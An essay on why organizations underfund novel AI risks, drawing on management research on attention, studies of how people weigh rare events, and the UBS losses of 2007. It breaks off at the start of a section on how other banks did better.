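# How organizational attention shapes which AI risks get funded

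## How a risk comes to have a budget

Organizational attention is the time and effort an organization's decision-makers give to some issues and not others. Management researchers have studied it since the 1940s, mostly to explain how companies choose strategies and respond to change. It matters for risk because a company faces more possible harms than its managers can examine, and it will pay to prevent only those noticed by someone who controls money.

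Two risks with the same expected loss can receive very different funding. Suppose an insurer loses $500,000 to forged claims in one year out of five, and the AI system it uses to settle claims has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a failure costing $100 million. Each risk has an expected loss of $100,000 a year, and the AI failure is arguably worse because the firm might not survive it. Yet it would be unsurprising if the insurer had investigators, software and a budget for forged claims, and nothing for the AI failure.

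One explanation is that familiar, measurable risks crowd out risks that are new or thinly spread. This is plausible, but it is easy to say after a disaster, when everyone can see where managers should have looked, so it needs testing against more ordinary explanations.

### Familiar, measurable, novel and diffuse risks

A familiar risk is one the organization has already faced, with known losses, known remedies and staff who handle it. Impersonation fraud is familiar to a bank even when criminals use AI to imitate a customer's voice, because the bank already has loss figures for fraud and a team that fights it.

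A risk is measurable if people can estimate its frequency or size from data. Familiar risks are usually measurable, but unfamiliar ones can be too. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, gives the example of a hospital whose AI model for diagnosing skin cancer is less accurate on darker skin. The hospital could measure that gap on test images before any patient came to harm.

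A novel risk has little or no loss record, so someone has to judge its probability rather than calculate it from past losses. For most companies, AI misalignment, in which a system acts against the goals of its designers or users, is a novel risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that many AI risks have no base rates (past frequencies), and that the systems change so quickly that even recorded incidents are a poor guide to future harm.

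The harm from a diffuse risk is spread across many people, units or years, so no single budget holder bears it all. Overreliance on AI is an example. If staff in forty departments slowly stop checking an AI system's answers, each department head sees a slight drop in quality, and none has much reason to ask for money.

How a risk gets a budget depends on whose risk it is. AI developers train models, while deployers use AI systems in their own operations or products, usually systems that another company trained. Of the 100 largest companies by market value, Saeri and colleagues counted 96 that deploy AI and 13 that develop general-purpose models (some do both). A failure that a developer's engineers have seen many times may be new to a hospital that buys the model. The hospital also controls how the system is used but not how it is trained, so its budget can address only part of the problem.

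### From notice to money

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the official US guidance on how an organization should handle its risks: identify them, analyse them, rank them, respond to them and monitor them. The guidance describes good practice and is not evidence of what companies do. But it shows that several separate steps have to happen before anyone spends money, and each can go wrong.

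Before a risk can get a budget, somebody has to notice it, and people tend to notice what their job directs them to. *Attention and organizations*, a review chapter by Jonaityte and Warglien, describes an early study in which industrial executives saw mainly the aspects of a situation that concerned their own department. It also describes how managers notice when an accounting figure is out of line with its target and step in. This habit is sensible, but it will miss a harm for which nobody has set a target.

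The risk must then enter a risk register, which is an organization's list of recognized risks, usually with a score, an owner and a planned response for each. Large organizations keep many registers. Quinn and colleagues describe staff recording risks for a single computer system, then combining and ranking the entries at higher levels, until top executives receive a short list of the most significant ones. This process can miss risks that are spread across an organization. If forty departments each enter a minor loss of quality, all forty entries may drop out of the ranking unless someone adds them up first. The guidance from Quinn and colleagues calls for this step, but someone has to notice that the entries describe the same problem.

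The risk then needs a score and an owner. The score is usually exposure, which is the likelihood of the event multiplied by its impact. The insurer can take the likelihood of forged claims from its own files, but for the AI failure, the figure of one in a thousand has to be someone's estimate. A colleague who thinks one in ten thousand is equally reasonable will get an exposure of $10,000 instead of $100,000, and there are no records to show who is right. Even in cybersecurity, Quinn and colleagues observe, methods for putting risks into dollars are often ad hoc. A number stated with confidence can also mislead, as the Swiss bank UBS learned from its mortgage losses in 2007. A risk that cuts across departments may end up without an owner even when there are several natural candidates.

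Once a risk has a score and an owner, the owner competes with others for money to address it. Senior executives set spending limits and hand down budgets, in the words of the guidance, "to manage known risks". Under a companion NIST publication, staff add a priority, a chosen response and its projected cost to each entry. A high score without a costed remedy is therefore a weak case for funding. The insurer's fraud manager can ask for two more investigators and say roughly how much money they will recover, but the owner of the AI failure may be unable to say what the same money would buy.

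Last, the funding has to be renewed in the next budget round. Fraud keeps occurring, which is more or less enough to justify its budget every year. But if a year passes without an AI failure, the insurer can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the risk was negligible all along.

The result can be lopsided even if no single step is very unfair. If a familiar risk has a 95% chance of passing each of the five steps, it has a 77% chance of passing all of them. A novel risk with a 70% chance at each step has a 17% chance of passing all five. These figures are invented and assume that the steps are independent, but the compounding is real, so an investigator who looks for one decisive mistake may not find one.

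### The attention-based view

William Ocasio's attention-based view is the best-known theory of why some issues get an organization's attention and others do not. It builds on the work of Herbert Simon, who argued in 1947 that people in organizations cannot weigh every consequence of every alternative, although economists' theories of rational choice assumed they could. They attend to a few things, and the organization's division of labour and the decisions of those higher up largely determine which. Simon later wrote that a wealth of information creates a "poverty of attention". Richard Cyert and James March added in 1963 that the people in a firm have conflicting goals, which the firm often never reconciles. It attends to one goal and then another, for instance smoothing production first and satisfying customers afterwards. On this account, managers can sincerely care about both growth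 and safety and still not consider them together at the same meeting.

Ocasio's *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997) drew these ideas together. It defines attention broadly, as the "noticing, encoding, interpreting, and focusing of time and effort" by decision-makers on both issues and answers. Issues are the problems, opportunities and threats that managers recognize, and answers are the responses available to them, such as routines, projects and programmes. The theory rests on three claims.

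Decision-makers can focus on only a few issues and possible responses at once, and what they do depends on which ones they focus on. Concentrating on one issue makes it easier for them to act on it, but makes them less likely to act on the others.

Attention also depends more on the situation than on the person's character. Ocasio illustrates this with field experiments on littering by Robert Cialdini and his collaborators. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones. They littered even less when a clean place had a single piece of rubbish on the ground, or when they saw someone else drop litter there, although imitation would predict the opposite. Ocasio accepts the researchers' explanation that a single violation reminded people of the rule against littering. He suggests that meetings work in a similar way. A committee that meets in a factory will have manufacturing problems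 in mind, and its agenda and the length of the meeting affect how much effort each item gets.

Finally, rules and channels distribute attention across the organization. Channels are Ocasio's term for the occasions when people consider issues, such as meetings, reports, reviews and requests for funds. The firm's rules, job structure, resources and influential people determine which channels exist, who takes part in them and what counts as important there. Ocasio argues that managers value answers more highly when the firm already has the resources to carry them out, and that scarce attention and money therefore make a firm more likely to develop its existing routines than to build new ones. If he is right, a risk with an established team and an annual funding request has an advantage regardless of how large the risk is.

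The theory's breadth is both a strength and a weakness. In *The attention-based view*, Brielmaier and Friesl (2022) reviewed 173 articles that build on the theory and found that most study the firm as a whole and neglect the particular situations in which people pay attention to things. They argue that such studies cannot rule out other explanations. For example, a correlation between the make-up of a management team and a company's results might arise because an earlier shift in the company's direction changed both.

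### When issues compete

If attention is scarce, attending to one issue should weaken an organization's response to others. In *Attention Focus and New Opportunities*, Eklund, Raj and Eggers (2025) studied US electric utilities when rooftop solar panels and similar technology threatened their business of selling power from large central plants. The link between managers' attention to the new business and moves into it was weaker when managers also attended to a competing issue, and when they spread their attention over many issues. The researchers suggest that divided attention makes individuals hesitate and departments coordinate badly. They argue that the effect is larger in smaller firms, which have less attention to divide, and report broad support for their arguments.

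In an earlier working paper, *Looking out of the window & into the mirror* (2022), Eklund, Raj and Eggers followed 70 utilities from 2003 to 2019. They counted words about the old and the new business in executives' prepared remarks on 2,692 quarterly earnings calls with investors, and compared the counts with the share of household customers who had net meters a year later. Net meters let a household sell surplus power back to the grid. At utilities that talked least about the old business, an increase of one standard deviation in talk about the new business was associated with an increase of 0.37 standard deviations in that share. At utilities that talked most about the old business, the same increase was associated with a fall of 0.07 standard deviations.

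I would not lean on those numbers too hard.

 

Averaged over all the utilities, attention to the new business had only a weak and statistically uncertain link with its adoption, and the paper makes only limited claims about cause. A utility with a lot of money invested in central plants has reason both to talk about them and to discourage solar panels, regardless of how much its managers can keep in mind. The study also concerns a business opportunity, so it applies to hazards only by analogy. It does support the narrower point that an issue can be on the agenda and still not be acted on.

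Two other studies deal more directly with risk. *Competition and Beyond* (Sullivan, 2010) examines how the US Federal Aviation Administration makes airline safety rules. According to her university's summary, HKUST's *When Problems Compete for Attention* (2011), different types of safety problem competed when the agency proposed rules, and the type with the most problems got the attention. New problems also created urgency, which sped up the completion of rules and favoured simpler solutions. The number of problems doesn't measure their severity, so one serious, slow-developing hazard could lose out to many small ones, especially if its remedy is complicated. Mack and co-authors studied US banks from 2002 to 2010. According to the summary in *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024), banks whose top managers kept their attention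 focused and consistent were more likely to reduce their exposure to real-estate loans. This suggests that the consistency of attention may matter as much as the amount.

### Explanations other than inattention

A missing budget does not show that anyone overlooked the risk. At least three other explanations deserve a hearing.

Managers may have incentives to ignore a risk. If an insurer pays its head of claims to settle claims quickly and cheaply, spending money on testing its AI system makes that manager's results look worse, while a rare failure will probably happen when someone else has the job.

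Managers may have considered the risk, rationally judged that it was improbable or that the remedy was poor value, and put the money to better use elsewhere. An outsider who disagrees with their estimate may wrongly conclude that they overlooked the risk.

Or they may think it is someone else's job. This is a natural thought in a firm that deploys a model it did not build, and it is sometimes correct. MIT Sloan reports that, according to a survey of 272 AI experts, the people and organizations most vulnerable to AI risks are often not the best placed to address them. But responsibility does not seem to guarantee interest. Saeri and colleagues found that companies in the roles experts hold most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it publicly.

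These accounts lead to different expectations about what managers know and about what would change their spending.

| Explanation | What managers know | What should change the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | They have not considered the risk, or dropped it when other matters pressed | A reminder or a place on the agenda, with no new facts |
| Incentives | They know of the risk and gain by leaving it alone | Different pay, penalties or legal liability |
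| Rational discounting | They can give an estimate and treat comparable risks the same way | New evidence on the probability, the loss or the cost of a remedy |
| Someone else's job | They accept that the risk exists and can name who should handle it | A law, contract or job description that gives them the duty |

In practice the rows overlap, because incentives also direct attention. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying someone more for one task draws effort away from their other tasks, and Ocasio counts incentives among the rules that direct attention in a firm. A manager whose pay depends on speed may at first ignore a risk knowingly and after a few years stop noticing it. Jonaityte and Warglien describe employees who work hardest just before an evaluation and then ease off. Either rational calculation or limited attention would produce that pattern,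 and they conclude that researchers have yet to separate the two.

Inattention can even be rational. In the economic model of *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus*, an organization with scarce attention does best to excel at a few tasks at the expense of all the others. On this model, a firm must neglect some risks to do anything well, and should be judged on whether it chose sensibly which ones to neglect.

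Accidents are ambiguous evidence for the same reason. When a company starts spending on a risk after a competitor's disaster, its managers may have been reminded of a risk they had forgotten, or they may have learned that it was larger than they thought. Stronger evidence of inattention would be a budget that shrinks when managers become busy with an unrelated problem, although nothing about the risk, their pay or their duties has changed. The other three explanations don't predict such a cut unless the unrelated problem has also used up the money.

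## Why organizations underrate risks they have not experienced

Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of a particular disaster. A manager who serves five years has a 95% chance (0.99 to the fifth power) of never seeing it, and one who serves ten years has a 90% chance. If managers judged the risk only by what happened during their tenure, nearly all of them would put it at zero. The few who lived through the disaster would guess too high, since one disaster in five years suggests a yearly chance of 20%. The average of many such guesses would be roughly right, but most would be too low. The insurer's AI failure has a 0.1% chance each year, so 99% of managers would not see it in ten years.

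Managers can also learn from other companies. If 100 similar companies each independently faced a 1% annual risk, there would be a 63% chance of at least one disaster among them each year, so an industry that shared its records would soon learn that the danger was real. How seriously managers take the risk therefore depends largely on how they weigh other companies' disasters against their own experience.

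### Learning the odds from experience

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They tested this in experiments with 877 subjects. In one, most people thought that K is more often the first letter of an English word than the third. K is more often third, but words are easier to recall by their first letter. The shortcut usually works because common things tend to be easy to recall. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes an example memorable, and presumably also when they have no example to remember. For instance, an insurer's fraud manager can list last year's forged claims, but the colleague responsible for the AI system may have no past incidents to point to.

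*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested whether the way people learn the odds affects their choices. In the study, 100 students at the Technion in Israel chose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw only two buttons, one for each gamble. Each press showed one outcome drawn from that gamble, and students could press as often as they liked before making the choice that counted. Each student saw three of six pairs, and every pair included a rare event, meaning one with a probability of 20% or less.

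In one problem, which resembles a decision about insurance or prevention, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better, because the gamble loses 3.2 points on average. Among students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across the six problems, the share of students choosing the option with the better average differed between the two groups by an average of 36 percentage points. All six differences were in the direction expected if experience leads people to give rare events too little weight, though one was not statistically significant. The students who read the odds seemed to give rare events too much weight, as earlier research on described gambles had found.

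Students underweighted rare events partly because they stopped sampling early. The median number of draws was only 15 per problem, and on average across the problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the insurance-like problem, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected gambled, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. Students also gave more weight to what they had seen last. The second half of their draws predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare event is seldom the most recent one, so this habit would lead people to underweight it even after a large sample.

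*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. Fox and Hadar had attributed this underweighting to sampling error. On their view, someone who draws seven times and never sees the loss may be reasoning well from a misleading sample. If small samples are the whole problem, a shared record of other firms' accidents should mostly fix it for a company. If people also discount rare events that they know about, a manager could read that record carefully and still underrate the risk after several years without an accident.

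Hertwig and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with vaccination. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine. The doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children without incident, and may therefore worry less. A manager who reads a score in a risk register and then watches an AI system settle claims all year without trouble is in roughly the same position as the doctor. A trouble-free year is evidence of safety, but only weak evidence against failures so rare that they would be unlikely to occur in that many claims. If a system made a disastrous error in one of every 5,000 claims on average, it would have an 82% chance of getting through its first 1,000 without one.

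Applying results from these gambles to corporate disasters is a large extrapolation, because a point was worth two cents and the rarest event had a 2.5% probability, far higher than that of the events that ruin companies.

### How managers treat small probabilities

Managers tend to ignore very unlikely outcomes, however large the consequences, according to March and Shapira's *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987). The paper compared studies of how executives think about risk with textbook decision theory, in which a manager multiplies each possible outcome by its probability. It concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to probability estimates, and that performance targets strongly affect their decisions because managers focus on those targets. Shapira's later book *Risk Taking*, which draws on a survey of 700 managers, describes managers as building scenarios rather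 than estimating probabilities.

If this is right, small probabilities may work more like a threshold than a multiplier. Managers think about how bad an outcome could be and what they could do about it only when its probability is above the threshold. The insurer's staff might then argue at length over whether the chance of the AI failure is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, even though its budget depends more on whether someone can explain convincingly how the failure would happen. A company that has already had such a failure can do this by describing what happened.

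These managers have a reasonable defence. Estimates of very small probabilities are often little better than guesses, and someone who has seen many of them turn out to be wrong may be right not to let them settle a decision. But this is a reason to give an estimate little weight, not to treat the probability as zero.

### Near misses

A company that has never had a disaster may still have had near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. Near misses could make up for some of the missing experience, with little harm done, if people interpreted them as warnings.

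Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that people often interpret near misses as successes. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. The near-miss manager got ratings similar to those of the successful manager, and both differed significantly from the ratings of the manager who failed. In further experiments, people with information about near misses chose a riskier option than people without it.

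Some of this could be sensible learning. Foam debris struck space shuttles on many launches before a strike led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. An engineer might think it equally likely that a strike destroys the shuttle one time in ten or one time in a thousand, for an average risk of about 5%. The engineer should lower that estimate only to 4.8% after one harmless strike, but to 2.7% after ten. A long run of harmless strikes is therefore much stronger evidence than a single one that the hazard is less serious than people feared.

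Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their results could be explained by people lowering their estimate of the chance of failure after near misses. They concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering that estimate. A company's risk register could therefore list the right probability even though the person responsible for the risk has stopped pressing for money to address it.

The effect depends on how people see the near miss. In a later paper with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people made riskier choices when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and less risky choices when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The security writer Schneier (2015) reproduces the paper's abstract in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

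Some evidence suggests that organizations can encourage the more cautious reading. Design World describes research by Madsen and co-authors on in-flight anomalies in NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was more likely to recognize near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the significance of the projects. This fits Ocasio's claim that attention depends on the situation and not only on the person. It also fits an explanation based on incentives, since Madsen says employees are good at picking up what their managers really value.

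### How the effect of a disaster fades

Direct experience of a disaster gets people to spend money, but the effect may not last. Flood insurance in the United States is a fairly clean test because a flood barely changes the price of insurance, and residents of most communities can consult official maps and decades of records. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked policies in communities across the country. In the year of a major flood, the number of policies per person in affected communities rose by 8%. It peaked a year later at 9% above the pre-flood level, then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the pre-flood level.

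Communities that were not flooded but shared a local television market with flooded ones also bought more insurance, with an increase about a third as large. They responded just as strongly when the flooded community had a different flood history, although such a flood should be weaker evidence of their own risk.

A household that knew the full record would hardly react to one more flood. Gallagher simulated households that used all the floods since 1958 to estimate their risk, and the simulation could not reproduce the rise and fall in insurance policies. The pattern fits people who give recent floods extra weight, but it also fits a population in which newcomers know only about the floods since they arrived. The evidence for the second explanation is mixed. Policies fell faster in communities with growing populations, but counties with many people moving in did not differ reliably from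 those with few. A company would want to know which explanation applies to its staff. Good written records and a careful handover should help if the people who remember have left, but they may do little if the same people are still there and have stopped worrying.

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) found a similar cycle in companies. The paper developed its theory from NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on firms that introduced drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. After a serious error, a firm moved towards safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency and innovation. The effect on safety then weakened, and other activities took its place and led to further errors. *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the study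 covered 146 firms and that a serious error prompted them to run more extensive clinical trials and publish more articles on the results. Because trials are expensive, this is closer to evidence about budgets than most research on risk perception.

Forgetting is only one possible reason for the decline. Polidoro also mentions that outside pressure eases as the media and the public move on, which changes a firm's incentives. A firm that has fixed a fault also has less left to fix, so it might be sensible to cut back. The later errors suggest that the firms cut back too far, but confirming this would require comparing the harm from those errors with the cost of continuing the extra trials. Similar questions arise about voters' support for disaster spending and security budgets after a breach.

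### From individuals to organizations

The experiments with gambles and near misses studied individuals, and Gallagher's flood insurance data mostly reflect the choices of households. March and Shapira also wrote about individuals, although they were interested in the decisions managers make for their companies. An organization could judge risks better than its members do, because it can keep records for longer than anyone's career, employ specialists to read them, and require several people to agree before it spends money. But if those people have all lived through the same years without a disaster, they may all make the same mistake, and requiring more of them to agree will not correct it.

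Studies of companies and professional investors suggest that at least some individual bias survives inside organizations. *Do managers overreact to salient risks?* (Dessaint and Matray, 2017) examines firms near an area struck by a hurricane. The firms' own risk had not changed, yet their managers built up cash and wrote more about hurricanes in their financial reports. Both effects were temporary, and Dessaint and Matray judge the extra cash a mistake. *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* (Alok, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) finds that fund managers close to a disaster avoided the shares of companies in the disaster zone much more than distant managers did. Better local information did not explain the difference, which shrank with time. *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?* (Fich and Xu, 2025), a study of 357,649 shareholder votes, finds that mutual funds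 in areas hit by a hurricane became more likely to support environmental proposals immediately afterwards, even at companies the storm had not affected.

However, all three studies measure reactions to something that happened. It is much harder to show that a company underrates a disaster that has not happened, because its behaviour cannot be compared before and after the event. When spending rises after a disaster and then falls back, either the normal level was too low or the increase was excessive. Dessaint and Matray think the increase was excessive, whereas Gallagher notes that most researchers consider the normal level of flood insurance too low. A company with a small budget for a novel AI risk has no such benchmark. The research on individuals is therefore decent evidence that recent experience affects what organizations spend, and weaker evidence that they spend too little without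 it.

### When unfamiliar risks cause more concern

New technologies can alarm people who have never been harmed by them. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) describes studies in which the public rated a wide range of hazards, and two groups of qualities stood out. People dreaded hazards that seemed uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and fatal, and they regarded hazards as unknown when they were new, hard to observe or slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread was more strongly linked to concern than being unknown was. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths more closely than the public's did. AI misalignment is new and hard to observe, and some people think it could be catastrophic, so these findings suggest it should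 worry the public quite a lot.

Professionals can also react strongly to unfamiliar risks. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, surveyed people who set insurance prices to see whether they were ambiguity averse, meaning that they charged more when the probability of a loss was in dispute, even though the best estimate was the same. One scenario concerned an underground tank of toxic chemicals with an estimated 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million. The expected loss was $10,000. The underwriters' answers implied these premiums:

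| | Size of loss known | Size of loss uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on the probability | $17,500 | $24,400 |
| Experts disagree on the probability | $27,000 | $32,300 |

Disagreement about the probability was enough to raise the premium by more than half. The prices were hypothetical, only 32 underwriters answered this scenario, and fewer than a quarter of the companies Kunreuther and colleagues approached took part. But surveys of actuaries and reinsurers (who insure insurance companies) showed the same tendency. One actuary, pricing a disputed 35% chance of losing $100,000, multiplied the expected loss by 1.25 and called the adjustment a confidence factor.

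Working for an organization may strengthen this reaction. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in *Risk, ambiguity, and insurance*, asked people, including professional actuaries, to price insurance both as consumers and as firms. They showed more aversion to ambiguity when pricing as firms. In a real insurer, an actuary may add a margin for doubt and pass the price to an underwriter who adds another, perhaps without knowing about the first. Two 25% margins would raise a premium by 56%. *Ambiguity and risk taking in organizations* (1993), a reply to Kunreuther and colleagues, argues that researchers should also consider the politics of insurers' decisions, so a high premium may reflect more than how worried the staff are.

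Evidence also suggests that organizations usually know about the risks that later hurt them. Cranfield University's *Bridging the risk gap* examined the risks behind critical events and judged that 98% of them were knowable. Organizations had identified 94% of the knowable ones. The study calls the remaining 6% the "Lure of the Familiar", because managers concentrated on what was critical in their own experience and ignored other areas. These figures may be too high, since after an accident it is easy to find an old document that mentions the danger. Even so, they suggest that organizations mostly go wrong after someone has noticed the risk.

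### Why concern may not lead to a budget

An insurer facing an ambiguous risk can charge more for it or refuse to cover it. In interviews with Kunreuther and colleagues, reinsurers said they would probably insure an unfamiliar risk at a higher price, but they tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact. Neither response funds prevention. A company that is nervous about an AI system can similarly decide not to buy it or ask the supplier to accept liability. Once the system is in daily use, avoiding the risk becomes much more expensive, and the company faces the harder question of how much to spend on making the system safer.

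The underground tanks show that concern about a risk does not always lead to action. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that at least a quarter of the country's 1.5 million regulated tanks were leaking. Testing a tank cost about $1,000, while cleanup cost from $7,500 for a small leak to more than $1 million for major damage. Few insurers would offer cover, yet many owners, particularly small businesses, were reluctant to pay for testing or cleanup. Inattention alone is unlikely to explain this, because an owner who tests a tank may find a leak that is expensive to clean up. A company that tests its AI system similarly risks finding a fault that it then has to fix.

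Even a company that wants to know the truth about a risk may struggle to justify spending money to reduce it, because people are often as unsure about the remedy as about the risk. Suppose the insurer's managers double their estimate of the chance of the AI failure from one in 1,000 to one in 500, which raises the expected loss from $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A testing programme would cost $80,000 a year, but nobody knows whether it would cut the chance of failure by half or by a twentieth, so it could save anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 a year. The fraud manager asks for the same $80,000 and can show from past cases that it would prevent about $120,000 in forged claims. If there is money for only one project, and the managers give no extra weight to a loss that could ruin the firm, they will choose the fraud project even though they took the warning about AI seriously.

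## How risk measurement leaves some risks out

Even if risks without numbers tend to get less funding, an organization that measures more can still miss large risks. Large banks are a good test of whether more measurement helps, because they put a figure on most of their trading positions every day. In 2007 the Swiss bank UBS began to lose tens of billions of dollars, about half of it on securities that its main risk measure had treated as adding no risk.

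### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding over a stated period. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million expects to lose no more than $10 million on 99 days out of 100. The figure is convenient because it summarizes the risk of thousands of positions as one amount of money, which managers can compare with a limit. But it does not measure how large the losses could be on the worst 1% of days.

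Suppose a bank holds a position that has a 0.5% chance each day of losing $100 million and otherwise loses nothing. The loss is zero on 99.5% of days, so the 99% value at risk (VaR) is zero. Half of the worst 1% of days bring a loss of $100 million and half bring none, so the average loss over those days, called the expected shortfall, is $50 million. In a year of 250 trading days, the bank should expect the $100 million loss 1.25 times, yet its VaR would be zero every day.

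Adding up VaR figures can also mislead. If three traders each hold such a position and the losses are independent, there is a 1.5% chance each day that at least one of them loses $100 million. The 99% VaR of the three positions together is therefore $100 million, but each trader reports zero, so a head office that adds the three reports also gets zero.

Banks usually estimate value at risk (VaR) from past price movements, so a few calm years produce a low figure. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), a review of eleven large banks and securities firms by supervisors from five countries, reports that VaR rose by between 30% and 80% at most of the firms when they recalculated it with newer data. The firms also reported that losses exceeded VaR between two and sixteen times in the third quarter of 2007. Losses should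 exceed an accurate 99% VaR less than once a quarter.

### The UBS losses

UBS lost the most on the top layers of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a bundle of debts, in this case mostly securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. The bank that assembles the bundle divides it into layers called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche until nothing is left of it, then on the next one up. The top tranche, called super senior, loses money last.

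Suppose a collateralized debt obligation contains $1 billion of debt and the lower tranches absorb the first $400 million of losses. The owners of the super senior tranche lose nothing even if a third of the debt becomes worthless. They bear all losses beyond $400 million, but the market price of their tranche can fall long before then as losses use up the lower tranches.

*Subprime Crisis* (2008), the public summary of an inquiry by UBS's supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, explains how the bank came to own about $50 billion of these tranches. The tranches were rated AAA, the highest grade, so they paid little interest and were hard to sell. UBS's CDO desk kept the ones it created and bought others. It could borrow cheaply through the parent bank and earn the small difference between the interest it received and the interest it paid. Because this margin was small, the desk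 had to hold a large amount of them to make the strategy worthwhile.

UBS treated these holdings as VaR neutral, meaning they added nothing to its measured risk, so it left them out of key internal risk reports. A limit on face value would have constrained the holdings regardless of their VaR, but most of the business lines had no such limit. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought a formal review of one of the hedging strategies as a new kind of business might have led to such a limit. Instead, staff approved the hedges deal by deal, when UBS already owned the securities.

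Senior managers also saw the mortgage positions only net of hedges, so a position that staff considered hedged disappeared from the total. Some of the hedges covered losses only up to 2% to 4% of the position's value. A $1 billion holding with 2% cover would not appear in the net report, but a 20% fall in its value would cost the bank $180 million.

Stress tests, which estimate the loss in an imagined crisis, should have caught this. They were the main tool UBS's group executive board used to manage risk. But staff had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic, and prices fell far more than in any scenario they had tested. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a trade-press account of the bank's report to shareholders, UBS had based both its VaR and its stress tests on five years of fairly steady growth.

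UBS had several checks, but they shared the assumption that the AAA rating was sound. The people who assessed individual securities relied too heavily on the rating, and nobody at later stages corrected them. The VaR models, stress tests and management reports all built on their work, so one mistake made most of the checks fail. If the checks had been independent, each would have been a separate chance to notice the risk.

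Some people inside the bank saw trouble in the mortgage market. Its research analysts published evidence that the market was getting worse and gave investors a telephone presentation, "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" But they didn't expect AAA securities to suffer, so they gave no warning about them. The internal auditors came closer when they told a group risk committee that the lower tranches of a CDO can erode suddenly, which makes a AAA rating on a CDO different from one on a corporate bond. The Commission found no sign that anyone followed this up. The committee did order a detailed review of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

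By the middle of 2008 UBS had written down its assets by about $42.8 billion, including $21.7 billion on super senior CDOs. The Commission concluded that the bank had not known the size or nature of its exposure until August 2007.

### Why nobody at UBS stopped it

The Commission partly blamed distraction. In May 2007 UBS closed Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house investment business that had lost money. Moving its staff and positions back into the investment bank took up a lot of senior managers' time in the months when UBS could still have reduced its exposure, and the Commission judged that other issues did not get the attention they deserved.

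This is weaker evidence of inattention than it appears. Managers were busy with Dillon Read while a risk grew at the investment bank, but the two had similar trading strategies, so Dillon Read's losses were also a warning about the investment bank. Those losses led the risk committee to order its review. It is also unclear what managers would have done with more time. The investment bank's internal reports were optimistic until the middle of the year, and its traders were still adding super senior CDOs in the second quarter.

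The Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken reckless risks to earn bonuses, or that risk control staff had deliberately looked away. This counts against the simplest incentive-based explanation, but incentives can also affect people who act in good faith. The trade-press account says that pay at UBS rewarded short-term profit. Until the summer of 2007, the bank also charged all its businesses the same low rate for money, whatever they used it for. If it had charged desks more to finance hard-to-sell assets, they would have had a reason to identify those assets.

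Past losses seem to have pushed UBS towards the wrong securities. After losing heavily on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, the bank strongly preferred assets it could trade to loans it could not easily sell. Senior managers repeatedly turned down requests to lend more to heavily indebted companies. CDOs looked tradable, so they seemed to avoid the problem that had hurt the bank before. This is the part of the case that best fits the idea that familiar risks displace novel ones.

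However, the Commission was writing with hindsight, as it repeatedly acknowledges. It considered some of the decisions that harmed the bank justified when managers made them, and it treated the lack of limits on the size of the balance sheet as a legitimate business judgement. It still found that UBS had violated the legal requirement of proper business conduct. It would also have been awkward for the Commission to conclude that the crisis was easy to foresee, because it had supervised UBS while the exposure grew and acknowledged that supervisors had missed the danger.

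### How other banks did better

The supervisors' review is more useful here than an inquiry into one bank's failed strategy because its eleven firms had a range of results. An inquiry into one bank can't show which of its habits caused the failure, since successful banks may have had the same ones. The supervisors sent the firms a long questionnaire and met their senior managers in November 2007. Most of the firms relied on VaR, so using it does not explain why some lost much more than others.

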